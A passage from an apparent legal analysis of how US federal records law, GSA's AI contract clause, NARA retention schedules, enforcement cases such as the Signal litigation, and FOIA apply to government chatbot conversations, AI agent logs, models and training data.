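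The literal reading is probably too broad. The regulation is mainly about contractors who do an agency's work or produce data it has ordered, such as a survey, and a chatbot subscription doesn't fit that description well. A regulation also can't widen Congress's definition of a record, so a chatbot's answer would still have to be worth preserving. But the regulation does make legal control relevant, so an agency can't settle the question just by pointing out that someone else owns the server.

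That makes the contract important. On 19 October 2026, two months after the AI memo, GSA put into effect a standard clause for buying large language models, the technology behind chatbots. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reported that the clause applies to new GSA solicitations and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots and agentic systems among these products.

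The clause is a "class deviation" from GSA's regulations. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explained that this policy lasts until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule. Many existing chatbot contracts may not contain the clause yet, but GSA plans to add it to contracts on its main purchasing schedule through mass modifications.

Where the clause applies, the government owns its data, and the company may not train models on it unless the contract expressly allows this. The company must also let the agency export the data in open or standard machine-readable formats, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). These terms override the company's own commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

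The right to export partly answers an early concern about government chatbots. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024) quoted Enid Zhou, a lawyer at the center, on contract language between the Department of Homeland Security and OpenAI that referred to the "Company's record management and data storage processes". Zhou doubted whether the department could search for records there. An agency that can export its conversations can search them, if its staff know the conversations exist.

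The government has a weaker claim to logs. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reported that contractors must set up audit logging. But government data consists of "Data Inputs" and "Data Outputs", and GSA excluded metadata and logs from the outputs, according to Mondaq. An earlier draft defined government data more broadly, to include everything the government submitted and all data and content the model generated under the contract, according to Alston & Bird. Under the final version, the government probably owns the words of a prompt and its answer, but it may not own the company's log of who typed the prompt and when, which the security department in the National Archives' example would need.

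GSA added a definition of "Government Usage Context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works. A usage log could easily fit this definition, but an agency that expects to need the logs would be wise to name them in its contract.

Records are particularly at risk when a contract ends. The company must then permanently delete the government's data, including backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects confidential information, but it would also destroy any federal record that exists only on the company's platform. Legal 500 advises contractors to resolve any conflict with record-retention rules in advance. The agency has more reason to do so, because its own officials are responsible for safeguarding the records. It needs to export whatever it must keep before the company starts deleting data.

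The clause also requires preservation for 90 days after a security incident that affects government data. An employee who wastes time on a chatbot wouldn't normally cause such an incident, so the requirement is unlikely to preserve the log in an ordinary misconduct case.

### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, such as searching files, filling in forms and sending messages, without a person writing each prompt. None of the five common uses of AI in the National Archives' guidance involves an agent, so agencies have to apply the guidance's general test.

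A benefits office might tell an AI agent to deal with incomplete applications. The agent opens each case, looks for missing documents, writes to the applicant and closes the case if no reply arrives within 30 days. The letters and the changes to the case files are federal records under the ordinary rules. The log of the agent's intermediate steps is harder to classify, because much of the test is written for situations in which a person reads an answer and then relies on it, circulates it or saves it. In this example, it is possible that no one read the intermediate results.

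The better view is that the agency relied on those results anyway, because it let the agent act on them. For example, the agent's conclusion that an application lacks a birth certificate may lead directly to a closed case. The National Archives also reminds agencies that they must document substantive decisions reached "electronically" and protect the rights of people the government affects. If the applicant did send the certificate and the agent overlooked it, the log may be the only evidence of the error.

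The office should keep enough to reconstruct why the agent closed the case, but it doesn't have to keep every step. A search that failed and then succeeded a second later probably doesn't help explain the decision. If the office relied on capture alone and the log stayed with the AI company, the letter to the applicant would be a federal record, but the log showing the reason for it would not.

GSA's clause makes such logs easier to obtain. According to MeriTalk, a system that works through agentic steps must provide a summary of the steps it records, both in its user interface, if it has one, and through a programming interface from which the agency's software can fetch the information. The programming interface must also provide an administrative audit trail. The summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning. The agency still has to arrange to collect and store the summary, because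 access alone does not preserve it.

The White House's main policy on federal agencies' use of AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers AI agents. It includes fully autonomous systems and those that operate without human oversight. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, concentrated the paperwork on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, among other things. He presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding whether someone remains eligible for benefits.

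Before using such a system, an agency must write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its potential effects on privacy and civil rights, and the findings of a reviewer who did not help develop the system. The official who accepts the risk must sign the assessment. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it and "ensure proper system and use documentation". Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed these practices. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Most agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses.

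These documents describe a system in general, and an agency could complete all of them without keeping any account of what an agent did in a particular case. Vought set no rule on retaining prompts or logs of an agent's steps. When he mentions traceability, he means tracking datasets and monitoring a system.

He does, however, require agencies to offer people affected by high-impact AI decisions a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. An official reviewing the closed benefits case can hardly judge it without knowing which documents the agent opened and what it concluded from them. The office therefore has a business need for the log, which is enough under the National Archives' test to treat it as a federal record.

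## How long must AI records be kept, and what about models and training data?

An office that treats an AI agent's log as a federal record must check a records schedule to find out when it may delete the log. The National Archives' *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) cites section 3314 of title 44 of the US Code as the source of the ban on destroying records without a schedule, and calls violations "unauthorized disposal."

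If no schedule covers the log, it counts as permanent only for the time being. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a record's permanent status is final once the National Archives has determined that it is worth preserving, and it has not done so for an unscheduled prompt. The agency can seek a final decision by proposing its own schedule. If the two can't agree on a retention period, the agency must submit a revised proposal and keep the records in the meantime, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations.

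An agency can't avoid sorting by keeping every chat forever. Under the eCFR's *Implementing Disposition* (2009), an agency generally needs written permission to keep records past their destruction date. Exceptions include a court order and a need that will last less than a year. Many government-wide schedules already authorize longer retention, but only if the agency has a business use for the records.

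An agency also can't use another agency's schedule for its records. If GSA's chatbot stored another department's conversations, GSA's schedules wouldn't cover them, though the government-wide General Records Schedules might.

### The document matters more than the tool

The National Archives tells agencies to choose a retention schedule based on what they used AI to produce, and says that "the fact that AI was used is secondary." An email written with AI follows the schedule for emails, and a final report written with AI follows the schedule for that report. A letter denying someone benefits is therefore kept for the same length of time whether a person or a chatbot drafted it.

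This approach saves agencies from writing a new schedule for every AI product, and it prevents them from shortening the time a document must be kept by having AI write it. It works less well for prompts, because offices had few documents like them before. A prompt may resemble a database query, a note to oneself or an instruction to an assistant, and no single schedule covers all of these. For many prompts, the most likely schedule is General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2, which covers short-lived records.

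### What GRS 5.2 requires

The National Archives approved the current version of this schedule on 28 January 2023, according to its *Request for Disposition Authority* (2023). The wording was still in use in August 2026, when the Department of Energy updated its copy.

The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) covers **transitory records** (item 010), which an agency needs for only a short time, generally less than 180 days, and **intermediary records** (item 020), which exist for the "sole purpose" of creating a later record. Neither item covers a record that the agency needs for its legal or financial duties or to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making".

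The AI memo gives a shorter version of these rules, and the omissions matter:

- It doesn't mention decision-making in its description of either item.
- It describes an intermediary record as one "used in the creation of a subsequent record", which is much broader than a record with no other purpose.
- It says that an agency can destroy an intermediary record once the later record exists. Under the schedule, the agency must also wait until it has no further business use for the intermediary record.

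Where the memo and the schedule differ, agencies should follow the schedule, because it is the legal authority for destroying records. The National Archives wrote the memo to identify existing schedules, not to change them. An official who relied on the memo alone could destroy a record too early.

### Prompts behind a decision

The omission about decisions affects the director who read a chatbot's answer and chose to move a benefits form entirely online. If the director relied on that exchange, it is evidence of how the agency made the decision, so neither item of GRS 5.2 covers it. The agency should keep it with the other records of the decision, for as long as it must keep those.

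Relying on AI material in a decision is one of the things that can make the material a federal record, and it also rules out destroying the material quickly. The short retention periods that the National Archives emphasizes in Part II are therefore least likely to be available for the AI exchanges that matter most.

If the exclusion covered every decision, however small, almost nothing would be transitory. The introduction to GRS 5.2 refers to "significant decisions or actions", which suggests a narrower reading. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) also lists queries on electronic systems as examples of both kinds of short-lived record. A query for one-time reference can be transitory, and one that an official uses to create a later report can be intermediary. Many ordinary prompts would fit one of these descriptions.

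According to the same page, item 020 doesn't cover early versions of a record if they contain information "demonstrating decision making" that the final record doesn't capture. In harder cases, an agency can therefore compare the prompt with the finished document. If an official told the chatbot to justify a decision that the office had already made, the resulting letter almost certainly won't mention that instruction, so the agency can't destroy the prompt as an intermediary record. If the prompt only asked for a plain-English version of a paragraph that appears in full in the file, destroying it loses very little.

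AI meeting tools raise a similar problem. An agency can treat a recording as intermediary once it has a full transcript. Detailed minutes are also enough if the agency made the recording to produce them. A five-line AI summary is arguably neither a full transcript nor detailed minutes. The permission also excludes interviews and interrogations, so an agency that uses AI to transcribe an interview with a benefits applicant can't rely on this permission to delete the recording.

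The National Archives excludes certain "data output files" from item 010, including summarized information from electronic records that have no schedule. A chatbot's one-page summary of some memos probably isn't a data output file. But if an agency uses AI to condense an unscheduled database into a new table, the table may need its own schedule.

### Who decides that a record is no longer needed?

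Under item 010, an agency may destroy a transitory record when it no longer needs it, or after a period it has set in advance. A set period is probably better for chat histories. In its guide, the National Archives advises agencies to limit their use of the instruction "destroy when no longer needed" because it leaves the decision to individual users, often leads them to keep records too long or destroy them too soon, and is difficult to automate.

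Under the Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), staff must destroy transitory records by the time they are 180 days old. An administrator could set a chatbot account to delete conversations on that timetable, but this would also delete any prompt behind a significant decision unless someone had first moved it to the right file.

The department also tells staff to destroy electronic intermediary records at 180 days. That is harder to reconcile with the government-wide rule if the later document takes more than six months to finish. An official who spends a year on a report may still need the prompts from her first month.

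### An example, from prompt to final report

Suppose the employee who was exploring topics for a white paper settles on one. She saves her prompt and the chatbot's draft in an agency folder, emails the draft to a colleague and to her director, and finishes the paper.

The schedule for her email depends on whose mailbox it is in. Many agencies can use the Capstone approach, which sets retention by the account holder's job instead of the content of each message. Under the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 6.1* (2016), an agency approved for this approach keeps most employees' email for seven years and support staff's for three. Email from the accounts of senior officials, including the directors of significant program offices, is permanent. The National Archives reissued the schedule in January 2023. Under its current guidance, agencies transfer senior officials' email to the National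 Archives after 15 to 30 years or after declassification review, whichever is later.

| Material | Schedule | When the agency can destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, if its only purpose was to produce the draft | GRS 5.2, item 020 | Once the paper is finished and the agency has no further business use for the prompt |
| The AI draft in the folder, if it has no substantial changes or comments | GRS 5.2, item 020 | Once the paper is finished and the agency has no further business use for the draft |
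| The email in the employee's mailbox, with the draft attached | GRS 6.1, item 011 | After seven years |
| The email in the director's mailbox, if the director counts as a senior official | GRS 6.1, item 010 | Never |
| The final paper | Usually the agency's own schedule | Depends on the subject, and possibly never |

The email schedule covers attachments, so the draft may survive in a mailbox for years after the employee has deleted it from her folder. The prompt may disappear sooner because she never emailed it. If the director then relies on the exchange to choose the online form, the prompt belongs with the records of that decision, and the first row no longer applies.

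The final paper has no standard retention period. If it were a routine study of how the agency manages its own technology, unrelated to high-level decisions, a general schedule would allow the agency to destroy it after five years. A paper about how the public applies for benefits is more likely to fall under the agency's schedule for the benefits program.

An agency might want to base how long it keeps chatbot conversations on the employee's job, as with email. It probably can't use GRS 6.1 to do this, because the Code of Federal Regulations defines electronic messages as communication "between individuals", but it could propose its own schedule. The National Archives notes that schedules based on an official's role are common for senior staff, so there is some precedent for keeping an agency head's AI conversations permanently and deleting most other employees' after a fixed period.

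### When is an AI model a federal record?

The National Archives treats AI software as a federal record if an agency creates it, pays a contractor to create it, or "significantly modifies" a commercial product "so that the coding is unique". Its *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.1, General Technology Management Records* (2024) already stated this test in almost the same words and added that software and applications "typically aren't records".

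The distinction makes sense because code that an agency wrote to rank benefit applications would reveal a good deal about the agency, while a copy of Gemini would reveal little. An agency that subscribes to Gemini gets much the same product as other customers.

Many agencies will do something in between and adapt a commercial model. One method is **fine-tuning**, or training an existing model further on the agency's own examples, perhaps to sort complaints as its staff would. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, but usually doesn't change the program code. If "coding" is read literally, fine-tuning doesn't make it unique.

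That reading is probably too narrow. The National Archives lists "algorithms, models, or code" written by or for an agency as likely records, so a model can apparently be a record separate from its code. Its *General Records Schedule 3.1* (2019), which covers technology management, also uses a different test for commercial products. The test is whether the agency has modified them "considerably to perform a mission-related function". A model that an agency has trained to sort complaints seems to meet that test, but one lightly adjusted to follow the agency's spelling rules doesn't.

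The National Archives hasn't said whether fine-tuning counts, but an agency would be prudent to assume it does when the fine-tuned model performs the agency's main work. If the AI company hosts such a model's weights and won't release them, the agency has to negotiate for their preservation in the contract.

**Custom instructions** are standing directions that a chatbot receives with every conversation, such as "cite the regulation in each answer". They don't alter the product's code or weights, so they shouldn't turn commercial software into a record. But the instructions are text that agency staff wrote and use for official business, so they are likely to be records once the agency has saved them in its own system.

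The instructions given to an AI system may be its most informative part. If a benefits office instructs its AI agent to close any case with a missing document after 30 days, that instruction is in effect a policy and may belong with the agency's policy records. For routine instructions, the nearest general schedule is probably item 030 of GRS 3.1, which covers changes to a system's configuration and requires the agency to keep them until five years after the system ends or a new version replaces it.

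### Schedules for building and running AI systems

In Appendix A of the memo, the National Archives matches the paperwork for AI systems to existing records schedules. Most of it falls under GRS 3.1, which sets the retention periods below. An agency can nearly always keep the material longer if it has a business need.

| Material | GRS 3.1 item | When the agency can destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine correspondence and subject files about AI | 001 | After 5 years |
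| Design, development and testing records | 011 | 5 years after the system ends or a new version replaces it |
| Software written by or for the agency | 012 | When it has deleted the related database |
| Maintenance records and certain user logs | 020 | 3 years after the activity or procedure ends |
| Records of changes to the system | 030 | 5 years after the system ends or a new version replaces it |
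| Audits and evaluations | 040 | 5 years after the activity ends |
| Manuals and technical documentation | 050 or 051 | Never, if needed to preserve permanent electronic records; otherwise generally 5 years after the project or system ends |

Other general schedules cover purchasing, staff training, access logs and committees. The appendix doesn't list the impact assessments that the White House requires for high-impact AI. Item 011 is probably the closest match, since it includes privacy impact assessments and plans for reducing risk.

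The entry for software, item 012, fits many AI models poorly. It covers programs that exist "solely to use or maintain a master file or database" that has an approved destruction date, such as a program for opening one set of files, which has no purpose once the files are gone. A model that drafts letters for a whole department doesn't exist solely to use or maintain one database, so it isn't clear what event would permit its deletion. An agency that has built such a model would be safer with its own schedule.

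Logs may also fall under more than one rule. The National Archives puts some user logs under GRS 3.1 and system access logs under GRS 3.2, which covers information security. The National Archives' *GRS Transmittal 33* added two items for cybersecurity logs to GRS 3.2, but the appendix mentions neither. By June 2026, the National Archives was redrafting both because the White House policy behind them had changed. An agency should check which of these rules applies before it sets its AI logs to delete automatically.

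### Training data

Copies of agency records that an agency uses to train AI are likely to be federal records too, even if the originals are kept in another system. The National Archives explains in its guide that a copy is a record if it has a different function from other copies. For example, a copy of a case file that documents a benefits claim has a new function when an agency uses it to train a model.

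Data that the government doesn't own is likely to be a non-record. The National Archives' example is data that an agency buys under an agreement to return it to the vendor after training.

Ownership is a simple test, but it doesn't reflect how much the data influenced the model. If the vendor's data caused a model to reject valid claims, the agency may no longer have that data when it investigates. The agency could reduce this risk by keeping a description of the data and its source with the system's development records.

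The National Archives has been less categorical about borrowed data in the past. In its questions and answers on GRS 5.2, it applies item 020 to intermediary records that an agency receives under an information-sharing agreement or license, and tells the agency to destroy or return them as the agreement requires. Under that approach, data can still be a record even if the agency has to return it.

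### The two gaps in the schedules

The National Archives acknowledges that the General Records Schedules don't yet cover policy documents about an agency's use of AI or records related to training AI.

The gap is smaller for policy documents. Many agencies may already have a records schedule for their policies, especially those that senior officials create and manage, and that schedule may cover an AI policy.

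The National Archives says that no general schedule covers data that an agency manages separately for the sole purpose of training or developing AI. The schedule for intermediary records therefore doesn't apply to this data, even though the data exists only to help produce something else. An agency must treat the data as permanent unless it has its own schedule for it.

This can require an agency to keep copies of records after it destroys the originals. Suppose an agency copies 50,000 closed case files to fine-tune a model, and its schedule requires it to destroy the original files seven years after closing them. It would still have to keep the training copies, with all the personal details in them. Test data is treated differently because the National Archives assigns testing records to item 011. Developers often divide one collection of examples into a training set and a test set, so an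 agency might know when it can delete the test set but not the training set.

The National Archives said in August 2026 that it was considering adding both kinds of record to the general schedules, but it doesn't appear to have done so by late November. The government-wide schedules it had posted since the memo cover employee management, employee ethics, digitized records and temporary commissions.

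Agencies probably couldn't use a new AI schedule before the middle of 2027, even if drafting began in August 2026. The National Archives' *GRS Status Updates* (2026) listed no AI schedule in progress in June and estimated that a general schedule takes nine months to a year or more. Agencies also can't use a schedule until the National Archives issues it, usually in a batch with others. It had expected to issue one batch of six in July but didn't post four of them until late November.

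Until then, any agency that wants to destroy training data must get its own schedule approved. Such proposals are open to public comment, like those in the National Archives' *Records Schedules; Availability and Request for Comments* (2026). A proposal might therefore show outsiders what kinds of records an agency used to train its AI, and they could object before the agency destroys the copies.

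## What happens if an agency keeps too little?

The National Archives leaves each agency principally responsible for deciding which of its prompts and chat logs are federal records. It doesn't ask agencies to report what they decided.

The National Archives, the Attorney General, Congress and the courts can all get involved, but usually only after someone notices that records are missing or about to disappear. None of them routinely reviews individual decisions about what to keep.

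### What the law requires when records are at risk

Suppose an administrator deletes the chatbot exchange that the director relied on when choosing the online benefits form. If the exchange was a federal record and no schedule allowed the deletion, the agency head must notify the Archivist. Section 3106 of title 44, in the National Archives' *Records Management by Federal Agencies*, also applies this duty to "impending, or threatened" destruction, so an agency head who learns that a company is about to delete records should report it in advance.

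The agency head must also work through the Attorney General to recover records unlawfully removed from the agency. Courts have read "removed" literally. In *American Oversight v. Hegseth*, the lawsuit over officials' Signal messages, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington held that this duty doesn't apply to deleted records. The director's agency would have to report the lost exchange but not try to recover it. The recovery duty might apply if an official did the work in a personal ChatGPT account and kept the only copy when she left the government.

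The Archivist's duty is broader. If the agency head doesn't act within a reasonable time, or seems to be taking part in the violation, the Archivist "shall request" that the Attorney General act, and must tell Congress about the request. Boasberg found that the Archivist has no discretion in this, and that the duty covers deletion as well as removal. But he presumed that the Attorney General could decline the request.

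When the Archivist hears of a problem first, Section 2905, in the National Archives' *Records Management by the Archivist of the United States*, requires the Archivist to alert the agency head and help with any recovery.

All these duties apply only to records, so an agency head who believes the director's exchange was non-record material will see nothing to report. The Archivist could overrule the agency with a binding determination, but would first have to find out about the exchange.

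### How the National Archives monitors agencies

When the Archivist inspects an agency's records, the agency's staff must cooperate, but the inspection leads to recommendations, not penalties. If the law restricts access to the records, for national security or other reasons, the agency head or the president must approve the inspection. Each January, the Archivist must report to Congress and the White House budget office on the results and how agencies responded.

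The Archivist can also withdraw permission to destroy records under an existing schedule, for example if agencies were misusing the schedule for short-lived records to delete important prompts. Withdrawing it wouldn't protect prompts that agencies had classified as non-records, since agencies don't need a schedule to delete those.

Most routine monitoring relies on agencies' own reports. Fischer (2026), in *2025 Federal Agency Records Management Reporting Period and Questionnaires*, told agencies to submit their reports for 2025 between 9 March and 15 May 2026. Agencies had to assess their own compliance with the law and the National Archives' guidance, describe how they manage electronic records and email, and list collections of permanent electronic records larger than five terabytes. The reporting period closed three months before the AI memo came out, so the reports for 2026 are the first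 in which the National Archives could ask whether agencies are following it.

The National Archives also investigates particular losses of records, which it calls "unauthorized dispositions". It opens a file for each allegation and tracks the case until it is resolved, according to the National Archives' *Unauthorized Dispositions*. Journalists and private citizens can report a case by email. In August 2026, for example, American Oversight (2026) wrote to the Interior Secretary and the National Archives about allegations that Interior Department staff routinely shredded documents and used disappearing messages.

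The National Archives' *Unauthorized Disposition of Federal Records* lists cases since October 2016 and includes the opening and closing letters that the National Archives can release. In December 2025, the National Archives (2025) sent the Navy one such letter about records of a single patient's treatment at a naval hospital in Virginia. The case is number 93 for fiscal year 2025, so the National Archives opened at least 93 cases for that year if it numbers them in order. The number of cases is a poor measure of how much was lost, because a case could involve one patient's file or a whole department's email.

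In 2023 the National Archives also assessed how seven agencies handled unauthorized dispositions and what safeguards they had introduced after some of the cases closed.

For about a year, the person responsible for requesting enforcement had a conflict of interest. Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and acting Archivist when American Oversight sued over a Signal chat he had taken part in. Federal News Network's *Marco Rubio out as acting head of National Archives* (2026) reported in February that he had left the Archives post and a senior adviser, James Byron, had taken over its duties. The Senate confirmed Bradford Wilson as Archivist on 7 August 2026, two weeks before the AI memo, according to the National Archives' *Archivist of the United States*. Wilson holds the post full-time and doesn't also run an agency he may have to report.

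Outsiders have had fewer chances to question the National Archives' records staff. *Bimonthly Records and Information Discussion Group (BRIDG)* shows that the Archives canceled all six meetings of its public records forum in 2025. Staff had used the forum in June 2024 to discuss their findings on unauthorized destruction of records. The cancellations don't show that the staff investigated fewer cases.

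### What outsiders can ask a court to do

In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), journalists wanted notes of telephone calls that Henry Kissinger had moved from the State Department to the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court held that private parties could not make the government get the notes back. Congress had left enforcement of the Federal Records Act to officials rather than private parties, and under FOIA the department could not "withhold" papers it no longer held. Someone who learns that an official deleted a revealing prompt therefore can't sue under the Federal Records Act for its return.

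Congress strengthened the system in 1984 by requiring the Archivist to go to the Attorney General if the agency head doesn't. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), an earlier ruling in the White House email case, the D.C. Circuit decided which private lawsuits the system still allowed. It considered three kinds of complaint under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies.

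| Complaint | Can a court hear it? | A possible AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Employees destroyed records against the agency's own rules | No | An official clears chats that her agency told her to keep |
| The agency's recordkeeping rules are inadequate | Yes | An agency lets staff delete any chat they haven't saved elsewhere |
| The agency head or the Archivist failed to seek help from the Attorney General | Yes | The Archivist ignores a warning that a company will soon delete an agency's records |

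The court reasoned that Congress wanted officials, not private litigants, to deal with individual acts of destruction. But that system fails if the officials never ask the Attorney General to act, so a court can order them to ask. Under *Armstrong*, an agency's policy for retaining AI records is therefore easier to challenge than an employee's failure to follow it.

In *Armstrong* (1993), the D.C. Circuit ruled that agencies could not print out their email and treat the electronic versions as disposable, because a printout could omit information such as who received a message and when. The court also faulted the agencies for not supervising how employees sorted their email. An agency's policy on chatbot records could be inadequate for similar reasons if the agency files a chatbot's answers but discards prompts needed to understand them, or if it never checks which chats its staff delete.

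In *Public Citizen v. Carlin* (1999), an advocacy group challenged a general schedule that the National Archives had issued in 1995. The schedule let agencies delete email and word-processing files once they had copied them into a recordkeeping system, which could be on paper. Public Citizen argued that the Archivist couldn't authorize this for every agency at once without weighing the value of the electronic versions. A trial judge agreed, but the D.C. Circuit reversed. It held that the Archivist may write one schedule for a type of record common to many agencies, and that this schedule was reasonable because agencies had to copy the records first. The 1993 ruling didn't prevent this outcome, because the agencies then had no schedule allowing them to delete the electronic versions.

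A future general schedule for AI conversations would probably survive a similar challenge if agencies had to save a complete copy before deleting the original. *Carlin* offers less support for a rule that lets agencies delete the only copy.

The AI memo would be harder to challenge than the 1995 schedule, because a schedule gives agencies legal permission to destroy records and Part I of the memo only gives advice. Courts generally review only final agency actions with legal consequences, and the government would argue that the memo has none. Part II mostly refers to existing schedules. An outsider would probably do better to wait until an agency turns the memo's examples into a binding policy and challenge that.

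### The Signal case as a test

American Oversight sued in March 2025 after officials mistakenly added a journalist to a Signal chat about military strikes in Yemen. It asked the court to order better recordkeeping policies, enforcement by the Archivist, and preservation of messages while the case continued. Boasberg ruled on these requests in June 2025.

Boasberg found the written policies of all five agencies adequate. They required employees to copy every work message from an outside app into an official system, whether it concerned "an office holiday party or an airstrike". He cited an earlier case in which the policies were acceptable partly because they didn't give employees "unchecked discretion" over whether to comply with the Act. An AI policy based on the memo would be harder to defend, because it would leave employees to judge which prompts are worth saving.

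American Oversight also argued that the agencies' leaders had created an unwritten policy through their own behavior. Boasberg said the evidence concerned only one person at each agency. He contrasted this with a 2018 case in which Environmental Protection Agency staff were allegedly told not to take notes in meetings. He also contrasted it with a 2024 case about the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which deleted lower-level employees' email accounts 30 days after they left. A chatbot account that automatically deletes every employee's conversations after 30 days would be more like the 2024 case than the Signal case, if some of the conversations were records.

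American Oversight won a limited order on enforcement. The agency heads had to tell Rubio about any Signal chats they knew of that contained records at risk of deletion. Rubio then had to ask the Attorney General to act, and he had to notify Congress. The order didn't cover messages that had already disappeared. American Oversight had itself argued that nobody could recover a deleted Signal message, so Boasberg concluded that the Attorney General could do nothing about them.

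He also refused to order the agencies to preserve messages during the lawsuit, because the Federal Records Act doesn't provide that remedy. Courts can order preservation in other kinds of cases, including FOIA suits. *Judge Tells FEMA Officials To Preserve Signal Chats* (Rothauser, 2026) reports that a California federal judge issued such an order in a lawsuit over FEMA's restructuring.

The court never made a final ruling on the lost messages. In July 2025, American Oversight stopped opposing the dismissal of four of its six claims. The docket in *American Oversight v. Hegseth* shows that it kept the two about destroyed records, and that in September the two sides began trying to settle the case without the judge. American Oversight's page for the lawsuit (2025) lists new declarations from all five agencies dated 30 April 2026. The court dismissed the case the next day at both sides' request,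 according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat* (2026). The dismissal was "with prejudice", so American Oversight can't bring the same claims again.

More chats became public a few weeks later, after the legal group Democracy Forward obtained screenshots from the State Department through a FOIA lawsuit. Mediaite's *Pete Hegseth and Marco Rubio Stayed on Signal Chats, Records Show* counted 13 previously unreported chat groups from the first half of 2025, including one set to delete messages after eight hours. The White House called the records "old news" and said that Signal was an approved app.

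In *New Evidence of Potential Unlawful Destruction and Removal of Important Federal Records* (2026), Democracy Forward asked Edward Forst, then the acting Archivist, to begin enforcement by 10 July. The group questioned a State Department official's sworn statement that Rubio didn't use auto-delete for messages that might include federal records. Raw Story's *Rubio's lawyers retreat in court* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported in July that his lawyers had retracted the claim. The screenshots are undated and show the settings but not the messages, so they can't establish how many records were lost.

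Lawsuits did prompt some changes. On 21 July 2025, the day before it had to answer Democracy Forward's request for a preservation order, the State Department installed software to preserve messages on Rubio's government phone. The Yemen chat had become public four months earlier.

Congress can also investigate, but it too needs to know where to look. In *Raskin Seeks Signal Records After FBI Atty Auto-Deletes Chat*, Atkins (2026) reported in November that the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee had accused officials of "widespread destruction" of records. The committee had discovered that a top FBI lawyer was using Signal with auto-delete turned on.

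### If the only copy is on an AI company's servers

A lost chatbot conversation is in one respect a better case for enforcement than a lost Signal message, because an AI company may still have the conversation after the official has closed it, whereas Signal keeps no copies of its users' messages. Boasberg noted that in an earlier dispute over missing records, a court had been willing to order a request to the Attorney General when the government had "never once contacted" the companies that might have the records. If an outsider could show that OpenAI still held a federal record, they wouldn't face the problem that defeated American Oversight's request for deleted messages. Under GSA's new contract clause, the agency might be able to export the text itself.

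The outsider would first have to show that the conversation was a record. That would be easier to show for the prompt than for an answer the agency never downloaded.

Even then, the agency could argue that its head had no duty to report the loss, because section 3106 covers records "in the custody of the agency" and the company had the only copy. The outsider could reply that a contract giving the agency ownership of the text and a right to retrieve it amounts to custody. None of the cases above settles this. The reply would be much weaker if the employee had used a personal account.

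Delay is also a problem. Boasberg took almost three months to rule on American Oversight's requests, although the two sides had agreed within days to preserve the messages from the Yemen chat. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days and the agency won't agree to preserve them, the text could be gone before a judge rules. A FOIA request might provide a better basis for a preservation order, if the requester acts in time.

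Above all, someone has to know that the conversation took place. American Oversight could sue because a journalist had seen the Signal chat, and Democracy Forward could ask for a list of group names and deletion settings. A chatbot conversation may leave no such evidence. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". That is a fair description of an unsaved conversation that nobody else knows about, but it is less true of an agency's written AI policy, which an outsider can obtain and challenge without knowing what any official typed.

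## Can the public or a court obtain AI conversations that are not federal records?

If an agency still has the text of a chatbot conversation, it may have to give it to a FOIA requester or an opponent in a lawsuit, even if the Federal Records Act allows the agency to delete it. FOIA covers "agency records", and whether a conversation is one depends mostly on how much the agency controlled and used it. In a lawsuit, the first question is whether the conversation is relevant to the dispute.

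### The test for an agency record

FOIA doesn't say what makes a document an agency's, so the courts worked out a test. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a publisher wanted the department's copies of court decisions in tax cases. The Supreme Court held that an agency must have created or obtained the material and must control it when the request is made. The copies met both conditions, even though judges had written them.

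The D.C. Circuit, whose trial court receives more than three quarters of FOIA lawsuits, usually considers four factors when it decides whether an agency has control. Judge Wald's opinion in *Burka v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (1996) lists them:

- whether the document's creator intended to keep or give up control of it;
- whether the agency can use and dispose of it as it sees fit;
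- how far agency staff have read or relied on it;
- how far the agency has integrated it into its record system or files.

These overlap with the six circumstances in the National Archives' memo, but the two tests can give different answers.

| FOIA factor | Closest circumstance in the memo | How the answers could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to keep or give up control | The agency had control of the material | Under FOIA, a policy of letting staff delete chats is evidence against control |
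| Ability to use and dispose of it | The agency had control of the material | Under FOIA, access that the agency never uses counts for little |
| Staff read or relied on it | The agency used it, relied on it or circulated it | Under FOIA, reading can count even if nobody acts on the text |
| Integration into the record system | The agency integrated it into its systems | Under FOIA, being somewhere on an agency's computers is not enough |
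| (None) | The agency must keep it for business or legal reasons | FOIA has no separate factor for whether a document is worth keeping |

Suppose a team saves a chatbot's comparison of two policies in its shared files, reads it and rejects it. The National Archives says that results an agency never acts on are likely not records, but it also treats sharing as a reason to consider something a record. A court could more easily find that the comparison is an agency record, because several employees read it and the agency controls the file.

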